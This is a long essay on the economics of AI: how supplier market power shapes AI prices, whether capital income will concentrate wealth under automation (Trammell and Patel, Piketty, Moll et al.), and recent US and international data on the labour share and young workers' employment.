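Displaced workers' wages limit these fees. Suppose a unit of some service takes $10 of skilled work and one hour of less skilled work at $30, and AI can replace that hour. Once every firm has adopted the AI, the displaced workers' wage falls to, say, $20. The supplier then cannot charge more than $20 to replace the hour, even if it had hoped to charge almost $30, because any firm could drop the AI and hire one of these workers instead.

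If the supplier also charges an access fee φ, on top of a firm's other fixed costs F, the highest possible usage fee is

p = m × (F/(F+φ))^(1/(σ−1)) − s

Here m is the cost per unit for a firm that goes back to hiring people ($30 in the example), s is the cost of the skilled work that AI users still need ($10), and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms. Without an access fee, p is $20. If σ is 3 and the access fee equals 56% of a firm's other fixed costs, p falls to 30 × 0.8 − 10 = $14.

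Under this formula, capping one fee shifts profit to the other. If a regulator limits the usage fee to $14, the supplier can add an access fee of 56% of fixed costs and firms will still adopt. The higher fixed cost reduces the number of firms by about a third, so customers have less choice. If the regulator caps only the access fee, the supplier raises the usage fee and firms raise their prices.

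Athey and Scott Morton also show how a supplier's market power can hurt displaced workers twice. In the robot example, more expensive robots meant higher wages. Here, a small rise in the AI fee raises the price of the service but brings no jobs back, because no firm rehires anyone until the fee passes the limit. With σ at 3, firms charge 1.5 times their cost per unit, or $60 before AI. The price falls to $18 if the AI fee is $2, but only to $45 if the fee is $20. A displaced worker whose wage has fallen from $30 to $20, and who spends a fifth of it on such services, is 15% worse off in real terms with the $2 fee and 29% worse off with the $20 fee.

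If AI is cheap, the worker would break even if these services made up about a third of their spending. At the highest AI fee, cheaper services could not make up for the lower wage even if the worker spent everything on them. This example holds other wages and prices fixed, and the double harm does not always occur in the full model. There, a higher AI price sometimes raises displaced workers' pay, particularly where the jobs they move into need skilled and less skilled people in fixed proportions.

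### Falling prices and small firms

AI has become much cheaper for a given level of ability. Stanford's 2025 AI Index calculated that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to 7 cents two years later. Better chips and algorithms would have lowered costs even under a monopoly, but a monopolist would have kept more of the savings.

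Much of the benefit to users never appears in company accounts. Economists call it consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay. In 2025 the economists Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated it for generative AI by asking Americans how much money they would accept to give it up for a month. The average was $98. For 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, compared with roughly $7 billion that the main suppliers earned from these products in the United States in 2024. This is good evidence that users, often of free versions, have gained as well as suppliers. But the estimate leaves out what some users may lose as workers.

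Cheap AI might also give small firms expertise they can't afford to hire. Otis and colleagues tested this by giving small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser through WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no difference to their results. Owners whose businesses were already doing well did about 15% better, while those whose businesses had been struggling did about 8% worse.

In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) expect AI to favour large firms at first and small firms later. Adopting AI has a fixed cost, which large firms can spread over more sales, so they adopt first. When AI gets cheaper, these large firms lower their costs and win customers, but some smaller firms also start using AI and win customers back. In their model, fitted to US data, industries become less concentrated once more than about 15% of firms use AI. About 18% of US firms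 already do. The model leaves out the advantage that headquarters may gain from recording local knowledge.

Their data on listed American companies fit this pattern loosely. Between 2010 and 2018, industries with faster growth in AI hiring became more concentrated. An increase of one standard deviation in that growth went with a rise of 8 percentage points in the largest firm's share of sales. The link disappeared between 2019 and 2025, which doesn't show that AI made industries less concentrated. The figures cover fewer than 90 industries and use job advertisements as a stand-in for AI use. In both periods, industries that hired more AI staff raised their prices further above their costs, so customers may miss out on part of the saving even where small firms catch up.

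### How a socially minded company would price AI

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their aims as benefiting humanity as well as making money. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work out what price such a company should charge if it has a monopoly. Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Their rule is

(P − C)/P = M/ε

where P is the price, C is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. For a company that cares only about profit, M is 1. Concern for the economy's total output pushes M towards 0, which means selling at cost. Concern for low-paid workers whom the AI would replace pushes M up, and so does concern about disrupting the labour market, which can take M above 1.

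Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 American occupations, imagining that an AI can do the work of each at half the cost. In a job that pays $40 an hour, the AI costs $20 an hour to run. A company that seeks only profit would charge about $26.40 an hour at first. A company willing to give up $1 of profit for $2 of benefit to the economy would charge about $23. As in the robot example, the wage falls to the price of the AI. Their assumptions about demand imply the following gains and losses at launch, for each hour that people used to work in the occupation.

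| Dollars | Profit-seeking price ($26.40) | Socially minded price ($23) | AI at cost ($20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | +26 | +40 | +60 |
| Workers in the occupation | −14 | −17 | −20 |
| AI company | +16 | +13 | 0 |
| Total | +28 | +36 | +40 |

Wide access and job protection therefore conflict. Each cut in the price of AI hurts the workers it competes with, but customers gain several times as much as those workers lose. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a monopolist with a social conscience should mostly avoid using its market power, except perhaps in the first few years. A company that gave equal weight to welfare and stability would start by charging 33% above cost for AI that replaces low-paid workers and 15% above cost for AI that replaces high-paid workers, and would eventually charge 20% above cost for both.

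Protecting the poor makes little difference to these results. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid workers in the United States, but the average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income because many cashiers live with someone who earns more. Many of the poorest households also have no earnings to protect.

Lehr and Restrepo also argue against taxing AI when its supplier has a monopoly, because the monopolist's markup already works like a tax whose proceeds go to shareholders. The argument for a tax is stronger when suppliers compete, because the price is then close to cost and a further price cut would add little to output. Even then, a planner who weighed welfare and stability equally would add only about 7% to the price of AI that replaces low-paid workers, and nothing in the long run. Korinek and Stiglitz's case for a robot tax assumed that robots sell at cost, so the two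 results conflict less than they appear to.

The calculation covers one occupation at a time, with 4% of its workers moving to other work each year. If AI could do most jobs at once, those workers would have fewer jobs to move to. Customers' large gains also depend on Lehr and Restrepo's assumption that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 3%. People might buy far more translation at half the price, but they would probably not file three times as many tax returns.

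### What competition policy can do

Merger control prevents suppliers from buying future rivals or companies that rivals depend on. It does little to reduce existing profits, but it can stop them from becoming permanent. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop NVIDIA from buying Arm, whose chip designs NVIDIA's competitors use, and NVIDIA dropped the deal. The purchase of Hugging Face raises a similar question, because the site distributes models that run on competing chips. Merger control is harder to apply to minority stakes. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that neither Amazon's nor Google's partnership with Anthropic qualified for a merger investigation.

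Access rules require the owner of a bottleneck to serve its competitors on fair terms. Athey and Scott Morton give the examples of phone operating systems and office software, whose owners often sell AI too and could shut out competitors' better products. Such rules reduce the bottleneck owner's profit, but the lost profit may go to another AI company unless that company also has competitors.

Interoperability makes switching cheaper. If moving to a new supplier would cost the translation agency $50,000, its current supplier can charge up to $50,000 more than a rival before the agency leaves. Standard formats and the right to take data along would reduce that margin. The European Union's Data Act is due to ban cloud companies from charging customers to switch from January 2027. *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a post that Claude drafted from one of Gans's papers, argues that rules on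 data sharing could also help start-ups, because established companies have more data to train on and collect more each time someone uses their product. The post warns that heavy-handed rules could discourage innovation.

Fee regulation has the most direct effect on profits if it covers both usage and access fees, but it is also the hardest to get right. A regulator would need to know what it costs to supply AI, which changes with every new model, and a cap set too low would reduce the incentive to develop better ones. Athey and Scott Morton acknowledge this risk, since monopoly profits may be the main reward for investing in advanced AI. A public shareholding would not require setting prices, because it shares out profits instead of reducing them.

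Governments can support open models by funding them or by declining to restrict them. This lowers model developers' profits and may raise chip makers', because people use models more when they are cheaper. Public computing capacity could help universities and start-ups train competing models, but buying NVIDIA's chips to build it adds to NVIDIA's sales. Public investment is also much smaller than private investment. In 2025 the European Union planned €20 billion for large AI computing centres, less than 3% of the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to spend, mostly on computing.

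Athey and Scott Morton suggest that countries that import AI could use access to their data or financial systems to negotiate better terms. They also warn that a country may lose the skills and companies it would need to do without foreign AI, and then have to accept whatever price the supplier sets.

### Cheap AI and the demand for labour

Competition lowers the price of AI but doesn't make workers harder to replace. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, workers in the affected occupation lose most when AI sells at cost. Athey and Scott Morton therefore want governments to combine competition policy with measures that give displaced workers productive jobs elsewhere, for example by hiring more teachers, nurses and carers and giving them AI tools.

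The two kinds of policy depend on each other. Suppose public hiring keeps the displaced workers' wage at $27 instead of falling to $20. With AI at $2 a unit, a worker who spends a fifth of their pay on the cheaper services is about 14% better off than before AI. But the higher wage also makes it more expensive for firms to go back to hiring people, so a monopolist can charge up to $27 for its AI. At that price, the worker is 9% worse off than before AI. Without competition, the supplier takes much of the benefit of the hiring programme.

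Public hiring works only while people do some teaching and care work better than machines, or while the public prefers people to do it. If AI could do that work just as well, a government could still pay people to do it, but their wages would be a form of transfer. Cheap services would then most benefit people with some other income to spend on them.

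## How capital income turns into extreme wealth

When AI makes services cheap and labour less valuable, people with income from something other than work benefit most. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that this kind of income tends to concentrate by itself. Rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people and earn higher returns on their savings. Their share of wealth therefore grows from one generation to the next until something interrupts it, such as a war, heavy taxation or an heir who spends the fortune.

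In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel apply this argument to AI. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can do all work. They predict that unless governments tax capital heavily and worldwide, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs.

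### Why extra capital used to help workers

Concentrated ownership of an asset makes incomes very unequal only if the asset earns a large share of all income. Trammell and Patel point out that two companies grow most of America's carrots, which hardly affects inequality because carrots are a tiny part of the economy. Piketty's argument therefore depends on capital's share of income staying high as owners accumulate more capital.

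Whether it does depends on how easily machines can take the place of people. If an economy has K units of capital and L units of labour, a standard formula for the capital share is

aK^ρ / (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)

Here a is the capital share at the start, when K and L are both 1, and ρ measures how easily machines can replace workers. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), which is the percentage by which firms increase their use of machines relative to workers when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines.

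Suppose total income starts at 100 and the capital share at 35%. Capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same.

| | Start | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | 35% | 5% | 35% | 63% |
| Owners' income | 35 | 7 | 78 | 194 |
| Workers' income | 65 | 139 | 146 | 114 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, owners with ten times as much capital earn only a fifth of what they did before, because the return on each unit of capital falls by more than enough to offset the extra units. At an elasticity of 2, owners' income grows faster than wages, although wages still rise.

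Trammell and Patel have good evidence that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has been below 1. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result to be very robust for the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which makes sense only if labour is what limits production. If a country had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that did the same work, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better, so inventors would have more reason to improve the robots.

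Piketty's contrary evidence comes from Britain and France in the mid-20th century, when both had less capital relative to output than before or since. If the elasticity were below 1, the capital share should have risen, but it fell. Trammell and Patel reply that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who excluded housing, corrected for depreciation and prices, and found that the pattern disappeared.

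### What changes with full automation

Trammell and Patel consider automation full when machines are plentiful and can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, even if some people still work. Extra robots would then stay useful no matter how many there were, partly because they could build more robots.

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, set out conditions that are together enough to drive the labour share to zero. The first four are that machines can do the work of any sector, robots can reproduce themselves, people are patient enough to keep saving, and their spending does not shift towards labour-intensive goods as they get richer. The fifth is that a person can own any number of machines but cannot accumulate skills in the same way, because skills are part of the person who has them. Most objections to Trammell and Patel's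 forecast dispute one of these conditions.

### From a high capital share to growing inequality

Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to 0.75. They expect it to go higher because rich and poor people hold different assets. Property, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. The Gini for shares in listed companies is probably well over 0.9. They suggest the income Gini could reach about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

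Inequality would stop growing if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and avoided sudden losses. For it to keep growing, some fortunes have to grow faster than others for a long time. If two families start with $1 million each, a fortune growing at 8% a year reaches $46.9 million after 50 years, while one growing at 5% reaches $11.5 million. The fourfold gap becomes 17-fold after a century. The gap is the same whether the slower family earns 5% and spends nothing or earns 8% and spends three-eighths of that income.

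Rich people can earn higher returns partly because the fixed cost of good investment advice is a smaller share of a large fortune. They can also buy into private companies, which most savers can't. In the United States, private firms held 8% of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel attribute the increase to the growing importance of assets such as unpublished technology, which outsiders find hard to value and which may lose value if a company describes them in public. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, but ordinary savers missed its growth from a start-up into one of the largest AI companies. AI might narrow the gap in returns by making private companies easier to value or by pooling small investors' savings, though Trammell and Patel doubt that it would close the gap.

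The same reasoning applies to countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods make their underused labour much more productive. A fully automated factory gains little from a local workforce, so Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop. A country's relative income would then depend mainly on how much capital it had at the start. Oil has helped Gulf states attract data centres, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. Foreigners also own many of the natural resources in poorer countries, including about half of South Africa's.

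### How automation raises returns before labour becomes useless

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, describe a way for automation to concentrate wealth while the economy still needs workers. Their model builds on Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model. Automating more tasks increases the demand for capital, and households will supply the extra capital only if it earns more. In the simplest version of the model, the long-run return on wealth is

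r = d + p × s × c

In this formula, d is the return that would make up for people's impatience, p is the yearly chance that a household loses its fortune, c is capital's share of income after depreciation, and s measures how reluctant people are to let their spending change over time. With illustrative values of 5% for d, 4% for p and 2 for s, raising c from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the return from 6.6% to 7.4%. Fortunes that survive then grow faster, which widens the gap between the largest fortunes and the rest.

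Moll and colleagues tested the model on the automation of routine jobs in the United States after 1980. In a simple version, the return on wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2%. A fuller version adds risky investments and differences in how exposed workers are to automation. In that version, the top 0.1%'s share of the top 1%'s income rises from about 35% to about 45%, three-quarters of the increase that Piketty and two colleagues had estimated.

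This probably overstates the effect of automation, because Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation to account for the entire fall in the US labour share over the period, and housing and companies' market power may explain part of that fall. A more obvious objection is that interest rates on safe government bonds have fallen since 1980. Moll and colleagues answer that rich people hold much of their wealth in businesses and shares, and estimate that the overall return on investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

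### Two simulations from 2026

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates 2,000 households while machines take over about 95% of tasks. It keeps the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.6, so it does not include the change that Trammell and Patel expect. In the model, some households persistently earn higher returns than others, and about 2% of households die each period and are replaced by newcomers with little wealth.

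| Spread of returns (standard deviation) | Wealth Gini | Top 1%'s share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 0.44 | 12% |
| 5 percentage points | 0.63 | 24% |
| 7 percentage points | 0.75 | 39% |

These figures are for an economy without taxes or benefits. Concentration levels off in all three cases because newcomers keep replacing old fortunes and wage earners keep buying shares. In a test that varied eight of the model's settings, the spread of returns had the largest effect on the wealth Gini. Persistent differences in returns can therefore make wealth very unequal even if capital and labour remain complements.

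Another version adds an AI supplier that charges well above cost and collects about 13% of the country's output. The wealth Gini ends at about 0.60 if the supplier's owners live in the country. It ends at 0.54 if they live abroad, but only because the statistics no longer include the richest owners. The foreign owners use their profits to buy the country's companies and end up with about 70% of its capital. Wossnig warns that 70% is the extreme case, because this version gives them nothing else to spend the money on. The supplier's domestic profits go to shareholders in proportion to what they already own, so the simulation leaves out a founder who owns a large part of one company.

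Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, questions whether automation has to increase the amount of capital. In the model's adverse scenario, AI displaces many low-skilled workers, makes retraining harder and quickly makes older equipment obsolete, while few households own a share of the profits from automation. Total consumption and capital both end up lower than without automation. In a more favourable scenario, productivity rises further, less equipment becomes obsolete and more households share the profits, so consumption and capital both end up higher. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States close to the boundary between these outcomes. Bayraktar chose the size of the most important effects instead of estimating them, so the results show which conditions matter but do not predict which scenario will happen.

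### Whether the capital share could reach 100%

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may make machines much better substitutes for people and raise capital's share of income. But that share can rise and still level off. For it to approach 100%, either human labor must become worthless in every task or capital must keep growing without limit. People will add capital only as long as it earns enough to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting to spend their money.

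Even when capital can easily replace labour, the long-run outcome depends on how easily. Suppose capital starts at three times yearly output, machines lose 5% of their value a year, and savers want a further 3% return. Capital must then earn at least 8% before depreciation. If capital's starting share of income is 35% and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2, accumulation stops when capital reaches 3.7 times its initial level, and the capital share settles at 51%. If the elasticity is 4, the return never falls below 8.2%, so accumulation continues forever and the labour share approaches zero.

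Albrecht adds that the progress that makes AI a better substitute for labour also makes last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, capital has to earn 33% indefinitely. A shortage of land or energy could push returns below that level at any point.

This is a strong objection to treating a capital share of 100% as inevitable, but 33% may be easier to reach than it looks. A robot that could build one copy of itself a year would earn a return of about 100% a year. Equipment also becomes obsolete that fast only while newer equipment keeps getting much better, and those improvements raise what each new dollar of investment can produce. Albrecht accepts that the capital share could settle at 70% or 80%, enough to make most people's income depend mainly on what they own. Albrecht also disputes Trammell and Patel's remedy, a tax on capital, because workers might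 end up bearing much of it.

### Work that only people can do

Another possibility is that some necessary work will always need people. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) points to farming, which once employed 80% to 90% of American workers and now employs fewer than 2%, yet labour still receives about two-thirds of national income. Machines made crops so cheap that spending moved to things machines did badly. A pound of corn costs about 10 cents at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs about $4, and much of the difference pays for transport, packaging and retailing. Similarly, computers are everywhere, but business spending on computer equipment and software is only about 4% of GDP.

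This argument corresponds to the first column of results in the table above, where the elasticity is 0.5 and abundant capital makes labour more valuable. It predicts that workers do best if AI is far better than people at some tasks but cannot do others. AI Frontiers accepts that the argument fails under full automation, when the owners of the machines would receive nearly everything.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) explains why such bottlenecks might not last. The paper divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as live performance, which doesn't have to. As the rest of the economy grows, bottleneck work becomes increasingly valuable, so automating it eventually becomes worthwhile if a computer can do it at any finite cost. Supplementary work is the only kind that may remain exclusively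 human.

Some people expect that remaining work to be worth a great deal. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises a rebuttal by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who argues that people will still prefer human-made content and human connection even if AI can do every job. Trammell took up this idea in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), using an example in which people's satisfaction is

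10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human-made ones. Machine-made goods matter ten times as much at the start, but people eventually have enough of them. If L stays at 1, human-made goods account for 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. A mild taste for human work could therefore keep the labour share high, even if nobody needed that work to live well.

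Trammell still thinks this is unlikely. Natural beaches and historical artefacts will also stay scarce, and their owners could collect the money instead. Countries at war may never have enough weapons, because each side needs more than its enemy. A philanthropist or someone who wants to live longer may always have a use for more capital. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. If machines offer much better entertainment, people may skip a mediocre play even when the ticket is free.

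Both these replies and the opposing view are guesses about future tastes. Forethought's essay more usefully distinguishes the labour share from typical wages. A few famous performers could keep the labour share well above zero while everyone else's wages shrank to a tiny part of the economy.

### Whether workers would be poorer

Workers can earn more even as their share of income falls, if the economy grows enough. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) conclude that new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's wages, and that it will raise average wages if investment goods such as machines get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have in the past.

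Moll and colleagues' conclusion depends on how much capital savers will supply without asking for a higher return. A productivity gain must go either to workers, as higher wages, or to owners, as higher returns. If savers will supply any amount of capital at the old return, owners cannot keep a higher one, and in the long run the whole gain goes to wages. In their own model, savers require a higher return to supply more capital. If productivity rises by 2.5%, capital receives 34.5% of income, and the cost of renting capital rises by 10%, owners gain an amount equal to about 3.5% of output. This is more than the whole productivity gain, so average wages fall. Workers whose tasks the machines have taken over lose more than the average.

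Restrepo reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion about wages under full automation. As in Korinek and Stiglitz's robot example, nobody can earn more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. But computing power is still scarce, so human work keeps some value. Suppose doing all the work people can do would take 100 units of computing power. Labour then receives at most 50% of income when the economy has another 100 units, and at most 1% when it has another 9,900. Total wages need not fall as computing power grows, because almost all the growth in income comes from the added computers.

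Total wages in Restrepo's model never fall below their pre-AI level. If they did, a group of workers could set up a separate economy without AI and produce what they used to. This holds only if skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. Workers who also need land or energy would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Wages fell in the robot example because workers had to share a fixed amount of other capital with the robots. Restrepo expects AI to also increase the supply of land and energy, which would limit such losses.

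The guarantee also covers workers only as a group. If computing power is plentiful and each advance in software immediately automates another kind of work, pay in the affected jobs can fall suddenly, while people in jobs that AI can't yet do temporarily earn more. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have more time to move to other jobs.

Trammell and Patel accept that wages could become very high in absolute terms, and object mainly to the inequality. Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that objection in *Dos Capital*, arguing that if everybody had a thousand times today's wealth and no longer aged, it would matter little that somebody else owned a galaxy, provided that politics stayed stable. But he concedes that great wealth tends to become political power, which would put that stability in doubt.

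### Whether fortunes would last

Families lose fortunes through bad investments, extravagant heirs, and division among many children. In Moll and colleagues' model, these losses limit how concentrated wealth becomes. Suppose surviving fortunes grow 2% a year faster than the economy. If 4% of families lose their fortunes each year, the top 0.1% end up with about 32% of the top 1%'s wealth. If only 2.5% lose them, that share is 63%. At 2% or below, concentration never stabilises. While production still needs labour, faster accumulation also limits concentration by lowering the return on capital. Full automation could remove that second limit, so that only the loss of fortunes would hold concentration back.

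Trammell and Patel also expect fortunes to be lost less often. New founders now displace some old fortunes, but if AI systems start the new companies, the owners of those systems will also own the companies. Young people now build wealth by saving part of their wages, and without wages they would depend on what their parents gave them. An heir who spent the family fortune could hardly earn it back, so parents would have more reason to put money in trusts that heirs cannot quickly empty. Charitable foundations could also grow. American law generally requires them to spend 5% of their assets each year, which would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

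Even so, a fortune needs more than high returns to last. Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but several of those assumptions are unstated. It holds only if people keep control of AI and remain the main owners of capital, and if whoever holds power respects their property for generations without redistributing much of it. If AI systems could own property, the best investors among them might end up richer than any human family. Mowshowitz considers it unwise to expect today's property rights to survive such a change indefinitely. If voters still had real control, Mowshowitz would expect them to redistribute a great deal long before a few families owned nearly everything.

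## What the data show so far

If AI were leading to a few families owning nearly everything, the early steps would show up in statistics on pay, hiring and share ownership. American workers' share of income is at a record low, but most of the fall happened before AI could have caused it.

### The US labour share

Workers in American businesses outside farming received 52.7% of output as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Across the whole economy, employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income that quarter, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below 50%. Corporate profits took a record share, according to International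 Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

Most of the fall in the US labour share came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI can account for the last few percentage points at most. The official share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) includes a chart in which the share is mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010 onwards. Revisions also make small changes hard to interpret. In May 2026 Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, gave 54.1% for the first quarter, but by August the figure for that quarter was 53.7%.

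Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4% and hourly pay by 0.7% after inflation, so workers became slightly better off while their share of income shrank. Among corporations outside finance, profit per unit of output rose by 18.7% and labour cost per unit fell by 0.8%. This is what the scenario predicts, but it can have other causes. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says the recent gains predate AI.

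AI could also lower the labour share without replacing anyone. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that spending on data centres is crowding out housing construction and manufacturing, which employ far more people for the same amount of capital. Demand for labour then grows more slowly, and so do wages. If this is the main effect, it should fade when the building boom ends, whereas the effect of tools that do people's jobs would not.

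### What the measure counts

Part of the long decline in the labour share comes from how statisticians count income, not from a transfer from workers to owners. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*, reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that this accounts for about 40% of the 7.5-point fall since the 1990s. After a 1986 tax reform, many business owners changed their firms' legal form and began to report as profit what they used to report as wages. Computers and software wear out faster than buildings, so a growing part of output only replaces old equipment. This lowers the measured labour share, although owners can't spend that output. The official figures also leave out pay in company shares until employees receive or cash in the shares. Goldman attributes the other 4.5 points mainly to higher markups, automation and weaker bargaining power.

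Self-employment is also a difficulty because nobody can observe how much of a plumber's income is pay for work rather than a return on the van and tools. Suppose a plumber with a one-person business earns $80,000 for 2,000 hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour for their work as employees in their sector. If those employees earn $30 an hour, the Bureau counts $60,000 as labour income and $20,000 as capital income. None of the $80,000 counts as employee pay in the 49.6% figure, which is one reason that figure is lower.

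Housing affects the two measures differently as well. National accounts include the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. In an economy with $60 of wages, $30 of profits and $10 of such rent, a doubling of the rental value of homes would lower the wage share from 60% to 54.5%, although no employer would have gained anything. The nonfarm business series excludes owner-occupied homes, so its record low is better evidence about how income is split between employers and workers.

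The choice of remedy depends partly on markups, the gap between a firm's prices and its costs. A firm that pays $60 in wages and $20 for equipment and sells its output for $80 has a labour share of 75%. If its competitors disappear and it raises the price to $100 without losing sales, the share falls to 60%, even though the same people are doing the same work. Competition policy could reverse that fall, but a different choice of AI tools would not.

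### Other countries

The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that workers received 52.4% of income worldwide, about 1.6 percentage points less than in 2004. The decline in the United States looks unusual among rich countries. *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* (Gutiérrez and Piton, 2020) found that company statistics outside the United States often include a lot of residential property. After Gutiérrez and Piton removed housing and corrected for self-employment, the labour share was roughly stable in most other large advanced economies. Those countries bought the same computers and robots, so technology alone is unlikely to explain the American decline.

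*AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (2025), by Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, uses data going back to 2000 to compare regions that produced more AI inventions with regions that produced fewer. Each doubling of AI innovation went with a labour share that was 0.5% to 1.6% lower, or less than one percentage point on an average share of 52%. High- and medium-skilled workers lost most, mainly through lower wages. Low-skilled workers' wages also fell, but more of them found jobs. The study measures AI innovation by patents, which show where people invent AI, and this is often not where employers use it. Most of the period also predates AI that can write text or code, so the study is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its present size.

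### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI comes from the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tracked the monthly employment of millions of workers and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones after late 2022. A November 2025 revision raised the figure to 16%. At that rate, if a firm's least exposed young staff grew from 100 to 110 people, a group of 100 in the most exposed jobs would have shrunk to about 92.

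"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment fell among US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. It compared people within the same firm in the same month, so a company that was cutting staff in every department would not produce this result. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, with no similar decline where they mostly use it to help them do the work themselves.

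The main rival explanation is that the exposed occupations declined for reasons other than AI. Technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and a change in tax law made software development more expensive in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they excluded technology firms or computing jobs, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out, since other office work also depends on interest rates. The early start of the decline also casts some doubt on their account, because few companies had reorganised their work around AI by early 2023.

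Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. Using online career profiles and job advertisements from about 285,000 American companies, they counted a company as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment at adopters fell by about 8% relative to other firms within six quarters, mostly because adopters hired fewer people. But firms that recruit AI specialists may also be reorganising in other ways that affect junior employment.

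In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (July 2026), Barr saw little evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy, but some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain jobs. For the second point, Barr cited Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic. They used the US government's household survey and found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. But 22- to 25-year-olds were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a new job in an exposed occupation, a result that was barely statistically significant. In November, Barr still saw "relatively little displacement of workers by AI", according to IANS's *US* (2026), and added that AI was increasing demand in some sectors and creating some new occupations.

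### Why Danish workers show no effect

The strongest evidence against large effects on earnings and hours comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers, in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to government records of earnings and hours. They compared workers who used AI chatbots with those who did not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, before and after chatbots arrived. They found no effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time, and only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain showed up as higher pay.

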